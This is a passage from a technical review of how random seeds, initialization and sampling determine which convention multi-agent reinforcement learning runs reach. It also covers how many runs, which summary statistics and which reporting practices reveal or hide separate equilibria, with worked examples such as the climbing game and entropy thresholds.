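Two runs with the same initial weights but different sampled games reach the same convention with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 10$, this is about 50% for a spread of 0.01, 67% for 0.1 and roughly 95% for 1. The last figure is less reliable because the calculation assumes small logits.

Thus, either the initial weights or sampling can determine the outcome in the same game. Small initial weights in the last layer give sampling more influence, while smaller steps and larger batches give the initial weights more. There is no such formula for a large network, so an experiment is needed to find out which matters more.

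### Crossing weight seeds with sampling seeds

In a crossed-seed experiment, the program uses one seed for the initial weights and another for everything it samples later. The researcher trains a run for every combination of the two and records which convention it reaches. Suppose that four weight seeds (W1 to W4) and four sampling seeds (S1 to S4) give these results, where L means left and R means right:

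| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | L | L | L | L |
| W2 | R | R | R | R |
| W3 | L | L | R | L |
| W4 | R | R | R | R |

Each of the four rows contains six pairs of runs with the same initial weights, and 21 of these 24 pairs (87.5%) reach the same convention. Pairs that share only a sampling seed agree 37.5% of the time (9 of 24), the same rate as pairs that differ in both seeds (27 of 72). Sharing initial weights makes agreement much more likely, while sharing a sampling seed makes no difference. If seven L's and nine R's were placed in the 16 cells at random, the rows would agree this well in only 48 of 11,440 arrangements, or 0.4%.

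Now suppose that the experiment gives this table instead:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | L | R | R | L |
| W2 | L | R | R | L |
| W3 | L | R | L | L |
| W4 | L | R | R | L |

Here, 87.5% of pairs of runs with the same sampling seed reach the same convention, compared with only 37.5% of pairs with the same initial weights. The early samples seem to push the agents towards the same convention whatever their initial weights.

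A third possibility is that runs sharing only the initialization seed or only the sampling seed agree no more often than runs sharing neither. The convention then depends on the combination of seeds. This is plausible for large networks, because the same random numbers produce different actions once two policies differ, so runs with the same sampling seed soon have different experiences. If hardware or parallel code can also change the result, the researcher needs to run each combination of seeds several times to distinguish its effect from that variation.

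In games with many conventions, average cross-play scores can replace the letters. The researcher compares the average for pairs of runs that share the same weights to the averages for the other two kinds of pair.

### What separate variation has found so far

Most experiments that vary initialization separately from other sources of randomness come from supervised learning. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) paired each seed for the weights of a new final layer with each seed for the order of the training data. The two had a similar influence on performance, and fixing either one reduced the variation only slightly.

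*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order. Neither kind of seed affected accuracy on familiar kinds of data, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar data by similar amounts. Similarly, some agents score equally well in self-play and differ only when paired with new partners.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the combination of initial weights and data order can matter. The study took the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds and trained a model on each of the 90 new combinations. A seed's original performance did not predict how well its weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other weights. But the study ran each combination only once, so some of the apparent interaction could be variation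 from other sources.

In reinforcement learning, Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the variance due to initial weights and the variance due to exploration. Bjorck and colleagues trained ten pairs of runs on each of five tasks. The two runs in each pair started with the same weights and early experience but then sampled independently, and the correlation between their scores was close to zero. The researchers conclude that good or bad initial weights do not explain why some runs fail. Ten pairs per task could miss a modest correlation, but the effect would have been obvious if the starting point fixed the outcome.

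These experiments used single agents and measured scores, which are of little use for studying choices between equally good conventions. Multi-agent experiments that cross weight seeds with sampling seeds are hard to find. Researchers usually do something closer to *TANDEM* (2026), a multi-agent training study that uses separate seeds for its simulated worlds and for learning. Its single learning seed, 42, controls the initial weights, the sampled actions and the order of the training batches, so their effects can't be separated.

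The claim that initialization decides which equilibrium training reaches therefore rests mostly on experiments with small games, such as Hu and colleagues' lever game and Shcherbinin and colleagues' stag hunt. Neither experiment shows that this holds in games like Hanabi, where agents sample millions of actions.

### Dating the moment a convention forms

A researcher can find out when a run's convention becomes fixed by saving checkpoints during training and forking the run from each one. A fork copies the complete training state, including the weights, the optimizer's running averages and any stored experience, then continues with a new sampling seed. If half the forks from a checkpoint reach the original run's convention and half reach another, the convention was not yet fixed at that checkpoint. It was probably fixed by the earliest checkpoint from which nearly all forks reach the same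 convention as the original run.

The proportion of forks that reach convention $k$ estimates $q_k(s)$, the probability of ending there from state $s$. The estimate is rough when there are only a few forks. Even if eight out of eight forks reach $k$, the true probability could be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level.

In the left-right game, the calculation above gives these probabilities for $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 10$:

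| Each player's probability of choosing left | Forks that end on left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 52.5% | 84% |
| 55% | 98% |

When both players choose left 55% of the time, they match in only 50.5% of games. The learning curve has barely moved, but the players are already almost certain to settle on left. A researcher who saves the first checkpoint only after the score rises would miss the period when the outcome became nearly certain.

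*Pretraining Representation Lottery* includes an experiment of this kind outside reinforcement learning, in which seven pretrained models were each fine-tuned with 14 different seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for about 90% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalized. Some pretrained models scored at least 0.31 every time and others never more than 0.10, while borderline models scored high or low depending on the fine-tuning seed. So for most models, the outcome was largely settled by the end of pretraining. Finding out more precisely when it was settled would require forking runs at several points during pretraining.

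### Runs that differ despite equal seeds

Before crossing seeds, it makes sense to run the same seed twice. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) ran this check in *GzDRL*, using a drone simulator they had designed to be deterministic. They trained five runs with one seed and five with different seeds on a hovering task. The same-seed runs had identical weights at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43, while the different-seed runs had an average final return of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

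Parallel code can break this agreement. In the conventional setup they used for comparison, the simulator and the controller ran as separate processes and exchanged messages. The delay before an action took effect varied, so the simulator sometimes advanced several steps before applying it. Over 100 trials with the same initial state, the drone's paths gradually diverged. A similar problem arises in multi-agent programs when several workers send experience to one learner and the order of arrival depends on how busy the computer is.

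Rounding differences on a graphics processor are much smaller, but sampling an action can amplify them. If two runs assign probabilities that differ by one part in ten million, the same random number will select a different action about once in ten million choices. After that, the agents in the two runs have different experiences, much as if one run had switched to a new sampling seed. This can change which convention the agents reach only if it happens before the convention is fixed.

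### When pairing seeds helps a comparison

Researchers who compare two training methods can train both on the same seeds and examine the difference seed by seed. In December 2025, Sharma, in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), analysed when this makes the comparison more precise. If the methods' scores have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ and a correlation of $\rho_s$ across $n$ seeds, the estimated difference has variance

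$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho_s\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

Pairing makes the estimate more precise when the correlation is positive, has no effect when it is zero, and makes the estimate less precise when it is negative. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9, one paired run gives the same precision as ten unpaired ones.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns a tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, outcomes with and without the basic income correlated at 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both growth and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, with a paired 95% confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

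Sharma suggests that the seed selects a basin, and that adding the basic income changes the policy only within that basin. In support, runs with the same seed usually ended less than 15% as far apart in economic output as runs with different seeds. For wealth inequality the figure was 50 to 70%, which is weaker support. But the seed also set the economy's initial conditions and random events, which could produce similar results without separate basins. Separating these explanations would require keeping the economy's random events the same and changing only the government's initial weights.

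Shcherbinin and colleagues' stag hunt is a clearer case because the paired runs share a known starting policy. Meta-MAPG reached cooperation from 42.6% of starts, and ordinary policy gradient did so from 27.0%. If the first group of starts includes all of the second, which nearly fits their results, the paired difference has a variance of 0.13 per start, compared with 0.44 for independent starts. A paired comparison would then need about 30% as many runs as an unpaired one for the same precision.

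The benefit of sharing a seed can disappear if the two methods use random numbers differently. For instance, adding a layer to a network changes how many numbers the program draws for the weights. If the rest of the program uses the same generator, every later draw changes too, and the methods no longer have the same start or experience. Using separate generators for weights, actions and the environment prevents this and makes crossed-seed experiments possible.

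## How many runs to train, and what evaluation protocols report or hide

A researcher who trains five runs and sees the same equilibrium every time may have missed another one. If new runs reach an equilibrium with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each run has a 20% chance of reaching an equilibrium, five runs will all miss it with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If that chance is $p$, a researcher needs $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ runs to see the equilibrium at least once with 95% confidence, or roughly $3/p$ runs when $p$ is small.

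| Share of runs that reach the outcome | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs needed to see it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Detecting that seeds disagree takes fewer runs than finding every convention, provided that no single convention dominates. If the conventions are equally likely, five runs all agree only about 6% of the time when there are two conventions, and almost never with the nine levers that pay 1.0 in the lever game. Reaching each of those nine levers at least once would take about 25 runs on average.

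In most games nobody knows how many conventions there are, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next run will reach a new one. If $n_1$ conventions each appeared exactly once in $n$ runs, that chance is about $n_1/n$. For example, if ten runs split over five conventions as 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the estimate is 3/10, so there are probably more conventions to find. The estimate is unreliable for very few runs. If five runs all reach the same convention, it is zero, which is too low.

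### An interval for a proportion

When an outcome never occurs in $n$ runs, its highest plausible rate is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. An outcome that never occurs in five runs could therefore still have a rate as high as 45%, and even after 30 runs the limit is just under 10%.

When an outcome occurs in $k$ of $n$ runs, with $\hat p = k/n$, the Wilson interval gives a range for its true rate:

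$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence.}$$

Two cases in ten runs give an interval of 6% to 51%, while twenty cases in a hundred give 13% to 29%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly with few runs. For two cases in ten, its lower end is −5%, and for zero cases its width is zero. Estimating a rate near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs.

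An example from single-agent learning shows how the interval helps compare two algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to improve reinforcement learning algorithms, and one of its test tasks is to drive an underpowered car up a hill. A run either solves this task, with a return of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. The original algorithm failed with all ten seeds, and the improved one succeeded with eight of ten. The Wilson intervals for the success rate are 0 to 28% for the original and 49% to 94% for the improved version. They don't overlap, so the improvement is clear even though the new success rate is still uncertain.

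An earlier test of the same improved algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed. With ten seeds, the average was −144.9. If the true success rate is 80%, three seeds will include at least two failures about 10% of the time, so the earlier result was only mildly unlucky.

### What a summary score leaves out

Suppose that ten runs of a game end in two equilibria, eight with a score of 10 and two with a score of 2.

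| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 8.4 |
| Median | 10 |
| Interquartile mean | 10 |
| Best run | 10 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 5.0 to 11.8 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 6.3 to 10.5 |
| Counts | eight runs at 10, two at 2 |

No run scored the mean of 8.4. The mean is still the right forecast of the average over many new runs, but a reader who sees only the mean can't tell these ten runs apart from ten that all scored between 8 and 9.

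*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) defines the interquartile mean (IQM) as the average of the middle half of the scores. Here it discards both low runs, along with some of the high ones, so the result doesn't reflect the second equilibrium. The IQM can also hide a rare good equilibrium. If eight runs scored 2 and two scored 10, the IQM would be 2. In the worked stag hunt, where about 16% of uniform starts lead to the stag, the IQM over many runs would be exactly the payoff for hunting hares.

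The median has the same weakness, and it can also jump. If six of the ten runs score 10 and four score 2, the median is 10, but if only four score 10 and six score 2, it is 2. A small change in the training settings can therefore look like a sudden improvement when it only changed how many runs reached each equilibrium. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar effect in neural networks of different sizes. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly, because larger networks succeeded with more seeds. The paper recommends separating the probability that a run succeeds from the scores of the successful runs. In the earlier example, these are 80% and 10.

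The best run shows whether a method can reach an equilibrium at all. If 10% of runs reach an equilibrium, the best of ten runs has about a 65% chance of revealing it. A best score therefore means little unless the researcher also states how many runs it was chosen from.

Choosing a typical run doesn't solve the problem either. *WATERFALL* (2026), a system for designing reward functions, trains ten seeds on most of its tasks, picks the run whose return is closest to the median, and has a vision-language model judge the behaviour from recordings of that run. This is a sensible way to avoid judging a reward function by a freak result, but in the example the model would only ever see a run that scored 10. If all the conventions gave the same return, tiny differences between runs' returns would determine which convention the model saw.

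Learning curves usually come with a shaded band, commonly a standard deviation or a confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that a standard deviation describes the spread between runs, while a confidence interval describes the uncertainty in their mean. In the table, both bands extend above 10, although no run scored above 10. With 100 runs in the same proportions, the confidence interval would shrink to 7.8 to 9.0. This would be correct for the mean, but readers could mistake it for the range of likely results, even though it contains neither of the scores that runs obtain.

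When every run scores either 10 or 2, it is better to calculate the interval for the mean from $q$, the share of runs that score 2. The mean is $10 - 8q$, and the Wilson interval for $q$ is 6% to 51%, so the mean lies between about 5.9 and 9.5. This range is lower than the usual interval and stays within the possible scores.

Bands are least reliable with few runs. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes many runs. For normally distributed scores, the correct multiplier is about 2.8 with five runs and 4.3 with three. If the first five runs all score 10, which happens 33% of the time in this example, the band has zero width and no multiplier can widen it. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that its intervals shrank, on a relative measure, from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. It concludes that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks,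 but also that a task can look settled after a few seeds when it isn't. The first conclusion is about the precision of a mean, but more seeds still help to find a second equilibrium. Going from five to 14 cuts the chance of missing one that occurs in 20% of runs from 33% to about 4%.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 runs per setting and found many performance distributions with two peaks or a long tail, even for simple algorithms on small tasks. On a spacecraft-landing task, a researcher using three seeds would most likely have drawn all three runs from the high peak and reported a good mean for an unstable algorithm.

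Discarding runs before computing a summary can hide an equilibrium. If a researcher drops the two low runs as failures to converge, every number in the table becomes 10. If filtering is necessary, the researcher should fix the rule before looking at the results and report how many runs it removed and their scores. Readers can then judge whether those runs learned nothing or learned a worse equilibrium.

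### When a robust summary is the right choice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) popularized the interquartile mean (IQM) for comparing algorithms over a whole set of tasks with only a few runs per task. One task with an extreme score can dominate the mean. The median resists extreme scores but varies more from one set of runs to the next, so it needs more runs for the same precision. The IQM is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and varies less than the median.

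Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. They draw runs at random with replacement, separately for each task, until they have as many as in the original data. They compute the IQM of this sample, repeat the procedure many times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Pooling the tasks makes this workable even when each has few runs, although the intervals were too narrow with only three runs per task.

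For the ten runs in the example, the bootstrap interval around the IQM extends from 6 to 10, because some of the artificial samples contain the low score at least three times. A careful reader would see from this interval that something is wrong with an average of 10. But bootstrapping can only redraw scores that the runs produced, so if five runs all scored 10, every artificial sample contains only 10s.

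The choice between the mean and the IQM depends on how the runs will be used. Suppose a second algorithm scores 9.5 in every run. The first algorithm has a higher IQM (10 against 9.5) but a lower mean (8.4 against 9.5). A developer who can train several times and keep the best run should choose the first, since the low runs waste only computing time. A developer who can train only once may well prefer the second. The case for keeping the best run assumes that agents will always play with the partners they trained with.

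One of Agarwal and colleagues' methods, the performance profile, keeps both equilibria visible. It plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored higher. For the ten runs, the profile would stay at 100% up to a score of 2, drop to 80%, and remain flat until 10, where it would fall to zero. The flat stretch shows that the runs form two groups, and its height gives the size of each. But when a profile pools many tasks, a split in one of them becomes a small step that is easy to overlook, so a researcher interested in equilibria should draw one profile per task.

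### What surveys of published work found

Warnings about seeds began with single-agent training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that two groups of runs from the same program could differ significantly in performance when only their seeds differed. They advised researchers to train many runs and average them. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) describe the example behind this warning, where ten runs split into two groups of five gave learning curves that looked like those of two different algorithms. They add that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

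Two equilibria are enough to produce this effect. Randomly splitting the ten runs in the example into two groups of five puts both low runs in the same group with probability 4/9, and then one group averages 10 and the other 6.8. Averaging all ten runs removes this false difference but gives 8.4, a value no run obtained. Henderson and colleagues' advice works for comparing algorithms but is not enough for someone who wants to know which equilibria the runs reach.

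*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 conference papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. Papers most often used five seeds in the two most popular sets of tasks, StarCraft battles (42% of papers) and simple navigation and pursuit tasks (35%). They summarized StarCraft results by the median about half the time. In matrix games, where separate equilibria are easiest to identify and count, every paper reported the mean.

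Gorsane and colleagues also found that papers reported widely varying results for the algorithm QMIX on the same StarCraft map. Differences in game version and training time explained some of the variation, but some remained after the researchers accounted for every detail the papers mentioned. They also reanalyzed the published scores of four algorithms on 14 maps, where QMIX performed best. By selecting only six of the maps, a typical number for a paper, they could make QMIX's advantage over another algorithm, VDN, disappear. They could run this test only because the original researchers had released the scores of all their runs.

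One proposed protocol asks for ten training runs per task. At regular intervals during training, researchers test the agents for 32 episodes and report the mean return with a 95% confidence interval. For the final comparison, they test the best joint policy from each run for 320 episodes and summarize the results across tasks with the interquartile mean (IQM), bootstrap confidence intervals and performance profiles. The protocol also asks for all settings, the code and the raw data.

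This protocol would improve on most of the papers surveyed, but it is meant for ranking algorithms. An outcome that 20% of runs reach has an 11% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs, and when it does appear, the IQM would often hide it. The protocol also has no cross-play test, so ten runs with ten incompatible conventions would get the same result as ten runs that agree. It does require publishing the raw data, which partly makes up for this because anyone can count how many runs reached each equilibrium, at least when the equilibria give different returns.

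*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that reporting had hardly improved. One paper in five didn't specify how it had combined its runs. The share of papers without a measure of spread was apparently 31%, compared with 33.8% before. The wording could also mean that only 31% gave one, but the first reading matches the "one third" in the earlier survey.

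In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, the benchmark that many of these papers build on, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five seeds for each combination. The runs took almost 139,000 processor-hours, not counting the search for good settings. For each algorithm and task, they reported the highest average over the five seeds at any test point in training, with a 95% confidence interval. Picking the highest of 41 or 100 test points makes the scores slightly too high, because part of any peak is luck. They did not include cross-play between seeds.

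### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

The first survey ends in April 2022 and the second in December 2022, so the evidence on later practice comes from individual papers. The five papers in the table are not a representative sample, because four of them test how agents perform with unfamiliar partners and are therefore more likely than most to report cross-play.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports two scores. The first is ordinary cross-play between seeds. The second, which Lucas and Allen proposed in 2022, is the average score with partners whose training methods were not designed for cooperation with strangers, in this case 40 agents from four self-play methods. The paper argues that cross-play between seeds is not a rigorous test by itself, because an algorithm could score well by making all its runs adopt the same odd convention.

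*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents 20 games in which the agents' interests partly conflict. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on every game under three kinds of reward, with seven seeds each, for a total of 6,720 runs. The whole study cost $10,500 in rented computing. Before claiming that results fall into two groups, they require Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from a single-peaked distribution. This guards against mistaking a few scattered scores for two equilibria. With seven seeds, though, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is only one group. They also report the fraction of results that stayed finite, whereas a simple pass or fail would hide how often training broke down.

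| Work | Runs per setting | Chance of missing a 20% outcome | Cross-play between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forkel and colleagues, two-player Hanabi | 4 | 41% | Yes |
| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* | 5 with two players, 4 with five | 33% or 41% | Yes, and with other methods' agents |
| *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* | 5 | 33% | Yes, with full tables |
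| Pant and Yu | 7 | 21% | Not among the listed evaluation methods |
| Wolski and colleagues | 8 | 17% | Yes, and between implementations |

Papers about coordination with strangers now routinely report cross-play, but they still train few runs. A few runs are often enough to show that seeds disagree, but not to estimate how likely each convention is or to rule out a rare one when all the runs agree. In the driving study, for example, the five seeds were compatible, but a substantial minority of runs might still learn something else. The shared starting policy makes this less likely.

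Cost explains much of this. If Pant and Yu's bill grew in proportion to the number of seeds, using 29 instead of seven would raise it to $43,500. A cheaper plan is to train a few seeds on every task and many on one or two whose equilibria are known. *RLDISCOVER* similarly uses three seeds on several of its tasks and ten on the hill-climbing task, because the outcome there was known to be either success or failure.

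Recent benchmarks also cover more tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms with top results on StarCraft and simulated football could do worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks. Testing on more tasks makes a ranking more trustworthy, but it leaves less computing time for running more seeds.

### Three meanings of reproducing a result

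Researchers use "reproducible" for at least three things, and a result can have one of them without the others.

Reproducing the same run means that someone else starts the program with the same seed and gets the same trained agents. This requires deterministic code and, in practice, the same kind of hardware. Nagarajan and colleagues built their deterministic implementation for this purpose. Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs and for studying one particular convention. But repeating seeds 0 to 4 gives the same five runs again, so it adds no evidence about what seed 5 would do. Researchers who want others to be able to test their agents can publish the trained networks, which anyone can then pair with new partners without repeating the training.

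A study's outcome distribution is reproduced if someone else trains new seeds with the same code and finds each equilibrium about as often. In the lever game, this can happen even if no new run picks the same lever as the original run with the same number, because the claim is only that each of the nine levers is equally likely. Suppose the original study found the worse equilibrium in two of ten runs and the repetition found it in five of ten. If the true rate is the same in both, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction 17% of the time, so the two studies don't contradict each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 20% and 50%, each study would need about 40 runs.

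A finding is replicated with new code when someone else rewrites the program from the published description and reaches the same conclusion, for instance that one training method gives more compatible agents than another. The exact scores and even the outcome distribution may differ, because details missing from the description can move the basin boundaries. The unexplained differences between published QMIX results show how much can change between laboratories. Wolski and colleagues' test with 22 variants of one program comes closest to checking this kind of replication for cross-play. The average hardly changed, although a single group wrote all the variants.

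The third kind matters most for claims about methods. The second matters to anyone who is about to train a new team and wants to know what to expect. A paper can fail on the first because another processor rounds differently, and still be right about the other two.

### A checklist for reporting

A reader who wants to know which equilibria a method reaches, and how often, needs the following from a paper:

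1. The number of runs, how the researcher chose the seeds, and what each seed controlled.
2. The self-play score of every run, in a table or a plot with one point per run.
3. The number of discarded runs, their scores, and the rule for discarding them.
4. The number of runs that reached each equilibrium or convention, how the researcher told them apart, and an interval for each proportion.
5. The cross-play matrix, with an error bar that allows for the fact that each run appears in many pairings.
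6. The conditions of the test: the number of games, the seating, and whether agents sampled their actions or always took the most probable one.
7. The point in training from which the tested agents come, and how the researcher picked it.
8. The number of settings or candidate programs tried, and whether the reported runs are new ones trained after the choice.
9. The code, the raw scores and the trained agents.

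The eighth item guards against luck in the selection. *RLDISCOVER* chose its algorithms by taking the highest scorer among many candidates, then retested the winners of one group, which scored lower on seven of nine tasks. The drops were small, but they would be larger if a lucky seed had put a candidate into a better equilibrium.

### The climbing game read against the checklist

Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark includes the climbing game, a small game with two separate equilibria. Two players each choose one of three actions and both receive the same payoff, given here with the first player's action as the row and the second player's as the column:

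$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 6 & 5 \\ -30 & 7 & 0 \\ 11 & -30 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The equilibria in which each player always chooses the same action give rewards of 11 and 7 per round. An episode lasts 25 rounds, so a team scores 275 if it always plays the better equilibrium and 175 if it always plays the other.

The benchmark gives the number of seeds, the rule for picking the test point, the search for settings and the code. For the climbing game it prints one mean and one interval per algorithm, with no scores for individual runs, no counts and no cross-play. In this case the counts can be worked out from the published numbers. Suppose that each team repeated one pair of actions for the whole episode, and that the published interval is two standard errors. Then only one set of five scores fits each algorithm's mean and interval:

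| Algorithm | Published return | Runs at 275 | Runs at 175 | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 195 ± 67.82 | 2 | 1 | 2 at 125 |
| COMA | 185 ± 48.99 | 1 | 3 | 1 at 125 |
| VDN | 175 ± 54.77 | 1 | 2 | 2 at 125 |
| QMIX | 175 ± 54.77 | 1 | 2 | 2 at 125 |
| MADDPG | 170 ± 10.00 | 0 | 4 | 1 at 150 |
| IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO, each | 175 ± 0.00 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

No IQL run scored 195. QMIX and IA2C have the same mean, but all five IA2C runs reached the second-best equilibrium, while the QMIX runs reached three different outcomes, including the best equilibrium.

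The runs at 125 and 150 had not reached an equilibrium. A return of 125 means a payoff of 5 per round, and the second player could raise it to 6 (a return of 150) by switching from the third action to the second. The first player could then raise it to 7 (a return of 175). The payoff of 5 comes from the pair of actions that do best on average against a partner who chooses at random, so the runs at 125 may have stopped improving early, when each player was still learning from its partner's exploration. Freezing one agent and training the other could raise the return in the runs at 125 and 150 but not in those at 175, so this test would tell them apart.

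The payoffs can also be used to estimate what the cross-play scores would have been. If a player from a 275 run meets one from a 175 run, they receive −30 in every round, whichever seat each takes. The players see the same observation in every round, so they would probably keep repeating their actions. On that assumption, QMIX's five runs would average −90 per episode in cross-play and IA2C's would average 175, although both algorithms have the same benchmark score. IQL, which has the highest published mean, would average −95.

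Five runs per algorithm are too few to say much about which one finds the best equilibrium most often. IQL's two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 77%, and IA2C's none in five with a rate of up to 45%. Grouping the algorithms by type gives a stronger hint of a difference. The three that choose actions by their estimated values (IQL, VDN and QMIX) reached the best equilibrium in four of 15 runs, while the six that train a separate policy network reached it in one of 30. If the type of algorithm made no difference, at least four of the five successes would fall in the first group only 3.6% of the time. But the grouping was chosen after seeing the results, so this figure overstates the evidence. A new test with about 36 runs of each type would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

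## Training methods that make separate runs agree

Training more seeds shows how often runs disagree, but to find out why, a researcher has to change the training. If removing one suspected cause makes separate runs compatible, that cause probably contributed to the disagreement. Three methods can test causes this way. A high entropy coefficient leaves training with only one possible outcome. Other-Play removes the benefit of favouring one of several interchangeable options, and off-belief learning stops agents from reading private meanings into each other's past actions.

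### Why enough entropy leaves one outcome

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite cooperative game has a finite threshold for the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ above which training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. This policy is also symmetric, so relabelling options that the game does not distinguish, such as the nine 1.0 levers, leaves it unchanged. They assume that a policy has a separate logit for every action after every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

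The reason lies in how the bonus changes each update. In a given situation, the logit $\theta_a$ of action $a$ moves at the rate

$$\dot\theta_a = w\,\pi_a\Big[(Q_a - \alpha\theta_a) - \sum_b \pi_b\,(Q_b - \alpha\theta_b)\Big],$$

where $\pi_a$ is the action's probability, $Q_a$ is the expected return after taking it, and $w$ reflects how often the situation occurs. The term $-\alpha\theta_a$ pulls every logit back towards zero, where all actions are equally likely. Returns are bounded, so when $\alpha$ is large the pull keeps all logits small, and every run ends up near the uniform policy. There, a small lean by one agent causes an even smaller lean in its partner, so leans die out and the policies settle at a single resting point. Applying a symmetry to a resting point gives another resting point. Since there is only one, it must be symmetric.

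An earlier version of the theorem also covered training with noisy gradients and steps of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in its proof, although they still believe the claim. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to real training runs, which use sampled games, finite steps and a neural network.

### The three-action game worked through

Forkel and colleagues' three-action game has the payoffs

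$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At low entropy, runs settle on either the first or the second action. The threshold can be calculated if both players share one policy. Let $s$ be the probability of choosing either of the first two actions. At a symmetric resting point each of them has probability $s/2$ and an expected payoff of $1-s$, while the third action always pays 1. At rest, a difference in logits equals the difference in payoffs divided by $\alpha$, so

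$$\ln\frac{2(1-s)}{s} = \frac{s}{\alpha}.$$

Now suppose the policy gives the first action a slightly higher probability than the second, with a gap of $\Delta$. The first action's expected reward is then $4\Delta$ higher, and the best response has a probability gap of about $2s\Delta/\alpha$. The probability gap therefore shrinks if $\alpha > 2s$ and grows otherwise. Setting $\alpha = 2s$ in the equation above gives $s = 2/(2+\sqrt e) \approx 0.55$, so the threshold for $\alpha$ is about 1.10.

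This agrees with the experiment by Forkel and colleagues, who trained five seeds at each of six coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that the threshold lay between 1.0 and 1.2. Doubling all payoffs would double the threshold, so a coefficient that works in one game may not work in another.

At $\alpha = 1.2$, the trained policy chooses the third action 44% of the time and each of the others 28%. Sampling actions from this policy earns only 0.69 on average. Forkel and colleagues therefore add a step after training, in which each agent always takes its most probable action. Here that is the third action, and the team earns 1 with any partner. The step is reasonable because, once the logits stop changing, they rank the actions by expected return, so the most probable action is also the best reply to a partner playing the trained policy.

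Whether the theorem holds depends on the form of the bonus. PPO's bonus rewards randomness only in the current choice. "Maximum-entropy" methods also reward actions that lead to situations where later choices will be random, and the theorem fails for them. Suppose a payoff of 2 in the three-action game leads to a second round with ten actions that all give zero reward. A maximum-entropy agent can collect more bonus in that round, so it gains by matching its partner on the first or second action. Raising the bonus coefficient then strengthens the incentive to break the symmetry.

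### High entropy in Hanabi and Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues tried ten coefficients in two-player Hanabi and picked the one with the best cross-play. They then trained new seeds with it so that a lucky first batch would not inflate the result. They tested the standard recurrent network and the version that processes public and private information separately. All scores come from agents taking their most probable action.

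| Players | Entropy coefficient | Standard, self-play | Standard, cross-play | Separate streams, self-play | Separate streams, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
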